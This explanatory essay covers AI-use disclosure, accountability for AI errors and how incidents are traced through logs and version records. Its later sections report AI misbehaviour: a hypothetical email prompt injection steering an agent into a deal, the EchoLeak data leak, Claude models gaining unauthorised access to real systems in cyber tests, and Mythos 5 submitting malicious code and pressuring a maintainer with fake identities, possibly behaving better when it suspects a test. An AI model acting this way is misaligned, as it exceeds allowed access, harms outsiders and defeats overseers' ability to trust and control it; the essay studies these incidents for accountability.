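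Whether something is material depends on the setting. Macquarie University's *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it* gives the example of spell-checking software. Nobody minds if a colleague uses it without telling them, because good spelling rarely matters much in itself, but using it secretly in a spelling bee would be cheating. For the house buyer, it is probably immaterial that AI formatted the report's contents page, but it is material that AI wrote the passage on the walls and nobody checked it, because the buyer might have paid for a second inspection had they known.

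The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body for online advertising, built its AI Transparency and Disclosure Framework on this principle. It published the framework in January 2026 and revised it in August. The January version called for a label when AI materially affected authenticity, identity or representation in a way that could mislead consumers. A synthetic celebrity endorsing a face cream would need a label, but resizing a picture of the jar would not. The framework combined visible labels with machine-readable data.

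The IAB's members include companies that sell, place and buy advertisements. They would bear the cost of any labels, including any lost sales, so they benefit from a test that requires fewer labels. They also have some interest in honest labels, because deceptive advertisements damage trust in other advertisements. The European Commission, which doesn't sell advertisements, reached a similar result for AI-generated backgrounds, so the test isn't merely self-serving.

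MarTech's *A practical framework for AI disclosure in marketing* likewise recommends deciding whether to disclose AI use by context, consequence and effect on the audience. Its writer, who also teaches at Georgetown University, contrasts this with the classroom, where students must disclose any generative AI they use for graded work. The stricter rule for students makes sense because graded work, unlike an advertisement, is supposed to measure what the person who produced it can do.

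Materiality has two versions, though, and they can give different answers. Suppose a player refuses on principle to buy games with AI-generated art. Knowing that AI generated a game's backgrounds would change the player's decision, so it is material under the broader version. Under the narrower version it probably isn't, because the backgrounds don't mislead anyone about how the game looks or plays. Tim Sweeney and Steam's defenders disagree partly about which version should apply. The IAB's January test used the narrower one, which protects people from false beliefs about the product but leaves out those who object to how a company made it.

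Nielsen Norman Group, a website and software design consultancy, gives companies five factors to weigh when deciding whether to disclose AI use in text in its PACED framework of September 2026. The framework starts from research on how people react to disclosures. The consultancy says those reactions depend on the audience, the type of content, what AI did and how much it contributed. Companies that use the framework therefore consider AI's role and extent, which a bare label omits.

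But it is advice for the party that discloses. If a company expects readers to think much less of an article once they know AI wrote it, that expectation is strong evidence that the information matters to readers, and it also gives the company a commercial reason not to disclose it.

### Who decides what is material

The main objection to materiality is that the party deciding whether AI use is worth mentioning is usually the one that disclosure would hurt, and the audience can't challenge a decision it never hears about. The discloser may also get it wrong in good faith. A surveyor who believes that a chatbot only fixed a report's grammar will consider its use trivial, and won't learn that it also changed what the report said about damp until someone finds the damp.

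One answer is to judge materiality by an objective standard, as the European Commission does for deepfakes. An image can qualify as a deepfake even if the deployer did not intend to mislead anyone. A regulator or court can then overrule a company that judged materiality in its own favour. But somebody has to discover the AI use first, so this works better for a fake image of a celebrity, which many people will recognise, than for a paragraph in a private report.

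Legislators can also make some of the decisions for the discloser. In December 2025 New York enacted a law requiring advertisers to disclose synthetic performers that they know are in their advertisements. The advertiser doesn't have to assess whether viewers would care. Fixed rules are easier to enforce, but they cover some harmless uses and miss harmful ones that legislators didn't anticipate.

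Sometimes a third party, rather than the writer, discloses AI use. Nielsen Norman Group shows a document to which Google Docs had added the notice "This section resembles AI text". The writer had no say in whether to include it. But a resemblance is weak evidence, and a notice based on the text alone can't show whether a person checked the facts. Some institutions consider human review decisive. Emory University's *When & How to Disclose AI Use* advises that public disclosure isn't always necessary once a person has reviewed and approved the final version.

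The most practical approach is probably to limit the published disclosure to what is material and to keep a fuller record regardless. The surveying firm could print one line on the cover about who checked the passage on the walls, and save the notes, the chatbot's draft and the final text. No disclosure would have listed the missing sentence about damp, because nobody had noticed it was gone, but anyone who later compared the notes with the draft could find the omission in minutes.

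## Who answers for the result

The buyer with the damp wall can start a claim without knowing which model dropped the sentence, or even that a model was involved, as long as some firm stands behind the report. On this view, the one thing a disclosure can't leave out is the responsible party. The argument goes like this:

1. Accountability for a mistake needs someone who can explain it and put it right.
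2. An AI model can do neither.
3. So a disclosure that names no person or organisation fails, however much it contains about the model.
4. A party that must answer for the result, whatever tools it used, has good reason to check the work and keep records. So a disclosure that names such a party may need little else.

### Explaining and repairing

People can get a remedy without finding anyone to blame. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme pays injured people regardless of fault, and in return they give up most rights to sue. Even there, the law had to name a body to pay them, and injured people have to know where to apply. The scheme also gives people little reason to explain how the accident happened.

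A chatbot asked about its mistake may give a fluent explanation that has little to do with the cause. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but the reasons they wrote hardly ever mentioned the pattern. If the surveyor questions the chatbot in a new session, it may also have no access to the old one.

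A model could restore the missing sentence about damp in seconds, but it can't pay to repair the wall because it owns nothing. Its provider can retrain or withdraw it, but neither helps the buyer.

This is partly a matter of law, which could change. Companies aren't human either, but courts can order them to pay because the law lets them own property and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a similar status, "electronic persons", for the most sophisticated robots. Critics objected that manufacturers could use it to escape liability, and the EU never adopted it. An AI agent with its own insured fund could in principle compensate people. Someone would still have to provide the money and decide how much was enough, and that person or company would be worth naming.

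### Rules that ask for a name

Early in 2023, a few research papers listed ChatGPT as a co-author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, ruled this out within months and added a separate section on AI in ICMJE (2026). ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* holds humans ultimately responsible for the accuracy of anything AI helped to write and tells authors not to list AI as an author.

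This rule applies however much the AI wrote. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, everyone named as an author should be able to take public responsibility for the work, and the corresponding author should supply data if questions arise after publication. Longwoods, a Canadian health-care publisher, similarly reasons in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology* that AI tools can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. But Longwoods also requires authors to describe, in both the paper and the cover letter, how they used AI, because it doesn't consider an accountable author a substitute for information about the process.

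The European Union comes closer to accepting a responsible party in place of a label, because reviewed text on matters of public interest needs no label if someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* mentions only the review in its one-line summary of the exception, but the Guidelines require both review and editorial responsibility.

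A publisher can rely on editorial control instead of human review. Editorial control is the actual power to approve, alter or reject a text on substantive grounds, such as an untrustworthy source. According to the European Commission, having an editorial policy is not enough. A research centre's blog qualifies after internal peer review, as does a public safety warning that an official approved before release, but a self-published, AI-generated book on climate change that no competent person reviewed does not.

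Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. An individual, an editorial board or a company can hold it, and the publisher may name a function instead of a person. The contact details can go in a website's terms and conditions, but the Commission would not accept an AI label there.

Whoever holds this responsibility doesn't necessarily owe anyone compensation. EU media law defines editorial responsibility as effective control over what a service publishes, "regardless of the existence of liability under national law". The Commission wants the AI Act's term to be read consistently with that definition, although it treats the two as distinct. A reader harmed by a reviewed article would therefore know whom to write to, but would still need legal grounds for a claim.

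The Commission's requirement that AI agents name their principal goes further than Article 50(1), which mentions only that they are artificial. The requirement therefore rests on the Commission's non-binding reading of the article. It covers agents that make bookings, manage correspondence or negotiate contracts. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will deal with people should build the disclosure into the agent's architecture for every situation where contact is reasonably likely. At key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back, the agent should also identify itself to the people instructing it.

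The provider has this duty, but only the user knows who the principal is. A provider can make its agent announce a name but has much less power to ensure that the name is true. The duty also doesn't cover background exchanges between agents if their output isn't meant to reach a person.

### What courts have held

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt read in a reply from the chatbot on Air Canada's website that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

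Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02 including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

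Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and nobody named a model or explained the error. The tribunal decided the case without this information. Moffatt did need to know whose website it was and to show what the chatbot had written, which he did with a screenshot.

Later rulings also held a person or company responsible. In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales dealt with a solicitor who had filed a document citing 18 cases that did not exist. His client had done the research, partly with AI, and accepted the blame. The court held that a lawyer can't leave the accuracy of legal research to the client, and referred the solicitor to his regulator. That September, a court in Hamburg treated a false statement by the chatbot Grok about how the campaign group Campact is funded as xAI's own, and issued an interim order against the company.

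A company can be identifiable and still not be held liable for what its AI produces. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. One reason was that OpenAI had warned users about errors, so a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. The court also found no negligence and no damage. A disclosure that helps readers be careful may therefore weaken a claim against the party it names.

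### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations oversees an IT system that automates welfare penalties, such as pausing someone's payments. In December 2024 the department hired the consultancy Deloitte Australia to review the system for about A$440,000.

The client department knew early on that Deloitte would use AI. In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said it had proposed specific tools and set out their risks, and that the client department had agreed to a ChatGPT-based set of tools for analysing computer code. The tools would run on the client department's own account with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

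Just before delivery, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house platform that runs on OpenAI's models, to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" the citations from a list of sources. People reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

The client noticed faults in the report's footnotes before publication but described them as formatting issues. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that an official sent Deloitte a list of the faults on 1 July 2025, including three links that led to "page not found" errors. Deloitte's final report followed on 4 July.

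On 22 August a journalist asked the department about nonexistent sources that Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed in the report. The department wrote to Deloitte that afternoon and asked for an answer by the end of the day. Questions about a court ruling followed five days later. The report had quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judge's orders in a case about unlawful welfare debts, but the orders had no such paragraphs. A check of the references then turned up smaller errors, such as the swapped first names of two accounting scholars.

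Deloitte told the Department of Finance on 2 September that AI tools had caused the citation errors, and that its client knew this. The client disagreed. In a letter released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), a deputy secretary replied that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references but had never attributed them to AI. She also noted that Deloitte had acknowledged not following its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and demanded that it return the final instalment of A$97,587.11.

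The corrected report went online on 3 October with a new note in its methodology section. The note names "a generative AI large language model (Azure OpenAI GPT-4o) based tool chain" licensed and hosted by the department (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). Rudge called the note a "confession" and concluded that the recommendations could not be trusted because AI had done the core analysis.

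But Deloitte had told its client that the note recorded the agreed use of AI, which was the code analysis. Deloitte's list of changes to the report included no note about the AI that had completed the citations. The note was accurate, as far as anyone has shown, but it directed readers to the approved use of AI instead of the step to which Deloitte had traced the errors. Rudge took the note as confirming what had caused them.

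Deloitte's account may not be complete either. According to the journalist's enquiry, the report cited an article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support advice on software architecture, but the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Formatting alone wouldn't produce that mismatch, so either a person chose the source badly or AI did more than tidy the citations.

The table considers what the department could have done with each kind of disclosure if it had come with the report on 4 July.

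| Disclosure | Before publication | Once the errors were public |
|---|---|---|
| "AI was used" | Little, since it had already agreed to AI for the code | Suspect AI, as Rudge did without a label |
| "GPT-4o was used" | Little, since it knew this about the code analysis | Ask about that model's known faults, but not tell the agreed tools from MyAssist, which also used GPT-4o |
| "AI completed the citations and shortened a case summary", with what people had checked | Have someone look up every source | Go straight to the citations and the summary |
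| "Deloitte answers for this report" | Nothing new, since it had hired Deloitte | Demand an explanation, corrections and money |

Because Deloitte was named, the department had someone to pursue, and this worked reasonably well. The firm corrected the report and refunded over A$97,000, about 22% of the fee, CFO Dive confirmed. In a letter (Deloitte, 2025), its chief executive apologised and took responsibility for the failure to follow proper review and oversight processes. By December, the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved government suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The report's recommendations stayed the same (Malay Mail, 2025).

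However, everyone knew Deloitte's name from the start, and the errors still went uncorrected for seven weeks until an outsider spotted the invented sources. Only the statement about process could have kept those sources out of the published report. The firm could have lost a contract, its reputation and a large client, which is about as much incentive to check as a named party can have. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, described another Deloitte report, on health staffing for a Canadian province, that cited several fake studies under real researchers' names.

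This suggests that naming who is responsible is not enough, and the Australian government seems to agree. Its plan for AI in the public service includes contract clauses that keep consultants fully responsible "regardless of whether generative AI is used", according to the Oberon Review. But the Department of Finance has also changed its standard forms for hiring consultants. A client can now forbid AI or consent to it, and a supplier that wants to use it must state which systems it will use, how and to what extent. The supplier must then check the outputs and keep detailed records.

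### Many hands, and the wrong pair

The surveyor's firm, the company that sells the chatbot, the developer of the underlying model and the business that hosts it may all contribute to one bad sentence. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, when writing about government officials. Naming one party could be arbitrary and could let the others avoid responsibility.

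A customer with a faulty kettle can generally go to the retailer, which then claims from the manufacturer. The party named in a disclosure can do the same: it deals with the injured person, then settles with the others involved, and needn't be the only one at fault. Deloitte's errors involved OpenAI's models and Deloitte's own platform, but the department still knew to write to Deloitte. Deciding who should answer would have been harder if the errors had come from the code analysis, because the department itself had licensed and hosted those tools. This arrangement can also be unfair to a small firm that has to pay the buyer in full but can't recover much from a large provider under their contract.

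A disclosure can also name someone too junior. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone". When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the crew of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disengaged and the pilots had to handle a confusing situation.

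Suppose the surveying firm gives its surveyor 40 AI-drafted reports a week to sign, with ten minutes for each. If the disclosure names only the surveyor, the person with the least say over the workload takes the blame. The obvious remedy is to name the organisation, and to name an individual only if they could have refused to approve the work. This fits well with the Commission's test for editorial control, which requires real power to alter or reject a text, and with its rule that employees are not separate deployers.

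Tadros and Karp's source said an internal review at Deloitte had linked the problems to human error, without deciding whether anyone had misused AI. The chief executive's apology, however, was about the firm's review and oversight. If Deloitte had blamed a careless employee, the department would have had less reason to ask why nobody had opened the cited sources.

### Parties that can't pay or can't explain

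A name is worth little if its owner has no money. It also weakens the incentive to be careful, because a firm can't lose more than it has. If an error happens with probability p and does harm H, a firm with assets A expects to pay only

p × min(H, A)

Suppose a missed patch of damp costs a buyer £60,000, the firm has only £10,000 to pay damages, and an extra check would cut the chance of missing the damp from 2% to 1%. The check prevents £600 of expected harm per report but saves the firm only £100. If it costs £500, society gains £100 on average but the firm loses £400. Compulsory insurance can fix this if the insurer notices which firms check and charges them less. A disclosure could therefore usefully name the insurer, though hardly any discussion of AI labels mentions this.

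Rich parties can limit what they owe too. Deloitte's letters carry a notice that a statutory scheme limits its liability. In its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a companion to the main report, Deloitte accepted no duty of care to anyone except the Australian government. Such disclaimers are common in consultancy and don't always hold up in court. But someone whose welfare payments stopped because of bad advice in such a report might have no claim against the well-known firm named on its cover. A disclosure should therefore identify both the responsible party and those it answers to.

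Nobody at the surveying firm can explain why the chatbot dropped one sentence and kept the next. The firm can still pay damages, since a court may need to know only that the report was wrong and that a competent surveyor would have caught the error. It can also explain its own decisions, such as why it used a chatbot for that passage and what the surveyor compared the draft with. Deloitte could not have explained why a model invents a book title, but it could identify the step where it believed the errors arose. This is often more useful to a client, who can change a supplier's procedures but not a model's weights.

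However, only the provider can stop the same fault from recurring in other firms' reports, and it will hear of the problem only if someone can tell it which model and configuration were involved.

### Speakers who need to stay anonymous

Some people have good reasons not to give their names. A worker might use AI to write up evidence of fraud, or a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband might have an AI agent look for a flat. A rule that every AI output must carry a name would put both in danger.

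Under European law, people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duty to label what they publish. That exemption doesn't extend to providers, so an agent built to the European Commission's Guidelines should disclose its principal even if the principal is a private person looking for a flat. The Commission doesn't say how much detail the disclosure needs.

One solution is for someone else to take responsibility for the result, as newspapers did long before AI when they published anonymous whistleblowers' accounts. Another is a registered pseudonym that works like a car's number plate. Strangers see only the number, but people with a legal right to know can get the owner's name from the registry. This protects someone from a violent ex-husband better than from a hostile government, which may be able to order the registry to hand over its records.

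### Linking an agent to its principal

An agent could give a false name, either on its own or because someone told it to. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compared this to aviation, which identifies each Boeing 747 as well as the type. Others could use the identifier to look up information about the instance, including whom to contact if it malfunctions. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues added "identity binding", which ties an agent or its actions to a person or company that the law already recognises.

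For the email about the boiler, it might work like this:

1. The surveying firm proves its identity to an organisation that issues credentials.
2. The issuer signs a credential stating that a particular agent acts for the firm.
3. The agent attaches the credential to its email and signs the message with its own key.
4. The seller's email program checks both signatures and displays the firm's name.
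5. If something goes wrong, the seller contacts the firm, or goes to the issuer if the firm doesn't reply.

This uses much the same cryptography as signed metadata in a photograph, but the signature is meant to lead to the agent's principal instead of the toolmaker. The European Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets, and a proposed version for businesses, could hold credentials that verify an agent's identity and what it is authorized to do.

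The seller needs to know what the agent is authorised to do, as well as whom it works for. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues proposed credentials that also set out what the principal allows the agent to do, building on the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The firm's credential might let the agent request documents but not agree a price. If the agent offered to take £5,000 off the price, the seller could see at once that the firm might not honour the deal.

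People with bad intentions won't apply for identifiers, so identifiers help mainly if banks, shops and other counterparties refuse to deal with agents that lack one. Chan and colleagues expected some of the demand to come from such parties. Criminals may also steal credentials or set up a shell company to obtain them, leaving the seller with a verified name but nobody it can hold responsible. Requiring a deposit or insurance before issuing a credential would help, but it would make agents more expensive for honest small firms.

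Agents can also hand tasks to other agents. If the firm's agent asks a second one to get the boiler records, the second agent's credential has to lead back through the first to the firm, or the seller will be able to trace it only to a software company. A valid credential shows only that the firm authorised the agent. If the firm claims that the agent ignored its instructions, the seller will need the limits written into the credential and a log of what the agent did.

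## Tracing an incident back to its cause

Suppose the surveying firm's insurer sends an investigator to look into the missed damp. The investigator has to find out why the sentence about the wall disappeared (causal attribution) and who must answer for that (attribution of responsibility). One is possible without the other. The tribunal in the Air Canada case made the airline pay without learning why its chatbot got the policy wrong. That was enough for Jake Moffatt, but it gave nobody the information needed to stop the chatbot from misleading other passengers.

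A full causal explanation doesn't settle who is responsible either, because most harms have several causes. The buyer would have known about the damp if the chatbot had kept the sentence, if the surveyor had compared the draft with the notes, or if the firm had allowed more time for checking. Responsibility depends on who had both the power and the duty to act differently. Logs can show who had the power, but the duty comes from a contract or a law.

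### Working backwards from the damp wall

The investigation might go like this:

1. Find the output. The investigator needs the exact text the buyer received and the time the chatbot generated it, because the firm may since have corrected its own copy.
2. Identify the system and the exact version. This is much easier if the firm stored the request number.
3. Recover the configuration and the logs, since a version name leaves much of a model's behaviour open.
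4. Replay the case with the same notes, version and settings.
5. Change one factor at a time and see whether the error becomes rarer.
6. Find out who controlled the factor that mattered.

Comparing the notes with the first draft at the third step may be enough to show that the chatbot dropped the sentence. The later steps help explain why and predict whether it is likely to do it again.

A single replay shows very little, because the software picks words partly by lot. If the chatbot drops the sentence with probability p each time, the chance of seeing at least one omission in n replays is

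1 − (1 − p)^n

If the error occurs in 5% of runs, a single replay would not show it 95% of the time. The investigator would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

Changing one factor at a time can also mislead. Suppose the firm's system prompt limits each section to 150 words, and the surveyor dictated unusually long notes about this house. The table gives invented figures for how often the chatbot drops the sentence in each combination.

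| | Short notes | Long notes |
|---|---|---|
| No word limit | 1% | 3% |
| Word limit | 2% | 40% |

An investigator who started from short notes and no limit would find that adding either long notes or the limit alone did little harm. In the case as it happened, with both present, removing the limit cuts the omission rate from 40% to 3%, and shortening the notes cuts it to 2%, so either change prevents more than 90% of the omissions. The firm could therefore use these measurements to blame the notes, and the surveyor could use them to blame the limit.

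Causal shares needn't add up to 100%, and nobody can simply turn them into shares of the bill. It is more useful to ask which factor should have been different. A surveyor who finds a lot wrong with a house should take long notes, so the factor to change was probably the word limit, which the firm controlled.

Testing every combination of factors would catch interactions between them, but ten factors that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, each needing dozens of replays. There are also some factors the investigator can't change. For example, only the provider can retrain a model without a suspect batch of data.

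### The records an investigator needs

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) worked out which records would explain a failure by an AI agent. They sort possible causes into three groups. System factors include the agent's training, system prompt and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its users and tools). Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent came across. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. This term describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't assume a human-like mind.

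Suppose the surveying firm's agent, which is only allowed to request documents, agrees on a price with the seller. It may have misread its instructions, which would be a cognitive error. The seller's email may have contained hidden text telling any AI that read it to accept the offer (prompt injection). That would be a contextual factor, and a filter that failed to catch the text would be a system factor. To test these explanations, the investigator needs the agent's instructions, the full email and the filter's log.

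Ezell and colleagues separate what an incident report should include from what developers and deployers should keep for investigators. The items on their list also differ in whether a public disclosure could include them.

| Record | What it helps to explain | Where it can go |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model and system version | Which other incidents came from the same system | Public disclosure |
| Settings such as temperature and random seed | How to replay the case | Public disclosure, if not sensitive |
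| Published model documentation | Training methods and known limits | Public disclosure, as a link |
| Names, versions and functions of the tools | What the agent was able to do | Public disclosure, in most cases |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that caused or allowed the error | Public disclosure if its owner agrees, otherwise the retained log |
| User's prompts, and the pages, emails and files the agent read | Unclear requests, bad information, hidden instructions | Retained log |
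| Reasoning traces, answers and actions | The point at which the agent went wrong | Retained log |
| Inputs and outputs of filters and scaffolding | Faults outside the model | Retained log |
| Tool calls, errors, and the tool's state before and after | Faults in a tool or in how the agent used it | Retained log |
| Detailed change logs | Whether a recent update introduced the fault | Provider's files, with a public summary |
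| Access to the model and its code | Whether a replay reproduces the fault | Secure access for investigators |

Roughly, a public disclosure can cover whatever was the same for every user that day, and the log records the details specific to this case. Some log entries can go into a report after someone removes the personal details.

A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, is among the most useful records because it can show a false assumption or an undesirable plan. But the trace doesn't always include what drove the answer, so an investigator should check it against what the agent did.

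Researchers found that EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let a malicious email make the office assistant give away confidential data without the user doing anything. Public advisories named the product and described the attack, and Microsoft fixed the fault. But Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the email's hidden commands from the user's or had distinguished them and followed them anyway. The two faults might need different repairs.

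Logs also have to be kept long enough. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. If a buyer discovered damp three months after moving in, a 30-day log would already have been deleted, so the surveying firm would need its own copy. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending that period if an investigation begins, and keeping logs longer where mistakes could be serious, such as when an agent can spend a user's money.

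Anthropic's search of its own test records shows why old logs matter. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which happened in January and was discovered in August. A 30-day retention limit would have erased those transcripts months earlier. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

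The transcripts also helped identify the cause, which the model's name and version would not have revealed. The tests' instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

Keeping so much information creates privacy and legal risks. Logs contain personal data, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) warns that attackers can sometimes recover identities even after a company has replaced the names. A log can also prove that whoever kept it was at fault, and Ezell and colleagues think uncertainty about liability may discourage organisations from documenting incidents. The EU's revised product liability rules partly counter this disincentive for products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defendant fails to produce relevant evidence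 that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective.

### Incident rates by version

A single case can show how a version failed, but finding out whether it fails more often than others takes many cases with the version recorded in each. In this invented example, a provider runs three versions of a model at once.

| Version | Outputs | Incidents | Incidents per million outputs |
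|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700,000 | 7 | 10 |
| B | 200,000 | 4 | 20 |
| C | 100,000 | 19 | 190 |
| All three | 1,000,000 | 30 | 30 |

Without version identifiers, only the bottom row is visible, and its rate of 30 incidents per million outputs describes none of the three versions well. That rate is three times A's and less than a sixth of C's. C produced a tenth of the outputs but 19 of the 30 incidents. If the provider moved C's work to A and the rates held, it could expect about 12 incidents per million outputs instead of 30.

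The pooled rate can also rise without any version getting worse. If C's share grew to half of all outputs, with A at 40% and B at 10%, the pooled rate would reach 101 per million. Someone who saw only that figure might waste weeks looking for a fault in the latest update.

The difference between A and B could be chance. They had 11 incidents between them, and if they were equally safe, B would still have had four or more of those about one time in five. C's record is far too bad to be chance, but its weights may not be the cause, since customers may use C for the hardest jobs. The provider could check by running the same cases through A and C.

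Calculating an incident rate also requires the number of outputs, which usually only the provider has. If every incident report named the version, outsiders would see that version C was involved in 19 of 30 incidents, but they couldn't tell whether it was more dangerous than the others or just used more. A regulator that wants rates therefore has to ask for the number of outputs from each version as well as the incidents.

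### Grok's prompts and code in 2025

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when they asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed a change to the system prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (quoted in Ezell et al.). The company said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

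In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. This time xAI blamed an update to code that fed the bot on X, and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. The update, which was live for about 16 hours, had brought back old instructions, including not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI reported that it found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions, including removing parts of them, which is the fifth step of the surveyor's investigation.

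If xAI's account is right, a label naming the model would have been equally accurate before, during and after each failure. A code that changed with the configuration would have been more useful, because it could have distinguished posts made during those 16 hours from the rest.

The published prompts only partly helped outsiders. Shortly before the July failure, xAI had added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and many people blamed that line. xAI's explanation focused on the old instructions instead. Outsiders couldn't rerun the bot with and without the code update, so they had no good way to tell which explanation was right.

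xAI's explanation may also be incomplete, even if it is true. Another model given the same instructions might have been blunt without praising Hitler, in which case the weights mattered too. An experiment that varies only the instructions can't test this.

For the public, xAI was responsible whatever the cause, because it controlled the weights, the prompt and the code. Whether the May change was authorised matters more inside the company, which may use the answer to decide whether to discipline an employee or fix the review process. The cause would have mattered a great deal to outsiders if another business had licensed the model and written its own prompt.

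### The UK test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests what advanced models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026, some agents acted against real people and organisations during AISI's hacking exercises on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in the worst case Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

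AISI knew which model had produced each run, so its records allow a real version of the comparison between A, B and C.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent and the shares are less reliable than they look.

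Several of the causes lay with AISI. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

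In October AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the incident in simulation. In a broader set of simulated exercises, six of the eight models tested attempted such an attack at least occasionally. Mythos 5 did so most often, in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. An investigator who knew only that the model was "Mythos" would have missed that difference. The meaning of the difference is less clear, because newer Anthropic models also more often suspected that they were in a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended), and they may behave better only when they suspect this.

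The replay also weakened the theory that Mythos 5 attacked because it lacked information. Giving it more evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise did not lower its attack rate, and explicitly telling it not to attack didn't always stop it. But when the researchers asked it directly, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person. An investigator who had only questioned the model might have concluded that it would not attack.

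Järviniemi and colleagues kept the cyber filters off throughout, so their results can't show how much of the behaviour those filters would have prevented. They suspect that the training rewarded task completion too strongly, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to test this.

Responsibility is awkwardly shared here, as it was with the word limit and the long notes. Anthropic controlled the weights, while AISI controlled the internet access, the filters and the prompt. A better-behaved model would not have attacked the project, and Mythos 5 could not have reached it without internet access. AISI accepts that its choices helped make the behaviour possible, and AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI no longer allows open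 internet access by default in cyber tests.

The two organisations also had to agree on who could read the logs. A few researchers at each had access to the full transcripts, and a larger group could read versions without the sensitive details. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. In a dispute over a survey report, the full log could similarly go only to an expert both sides accept.

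### What reporting schemes ask for

Laws and voluntary schemes differ in which incidents they cover and in how precisely a report must identify the system.

| Scheme | What it covers | Deadline | What it asks about the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | EU database number, serial or batch number, and software version, in the Commission's draft form |
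| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model |
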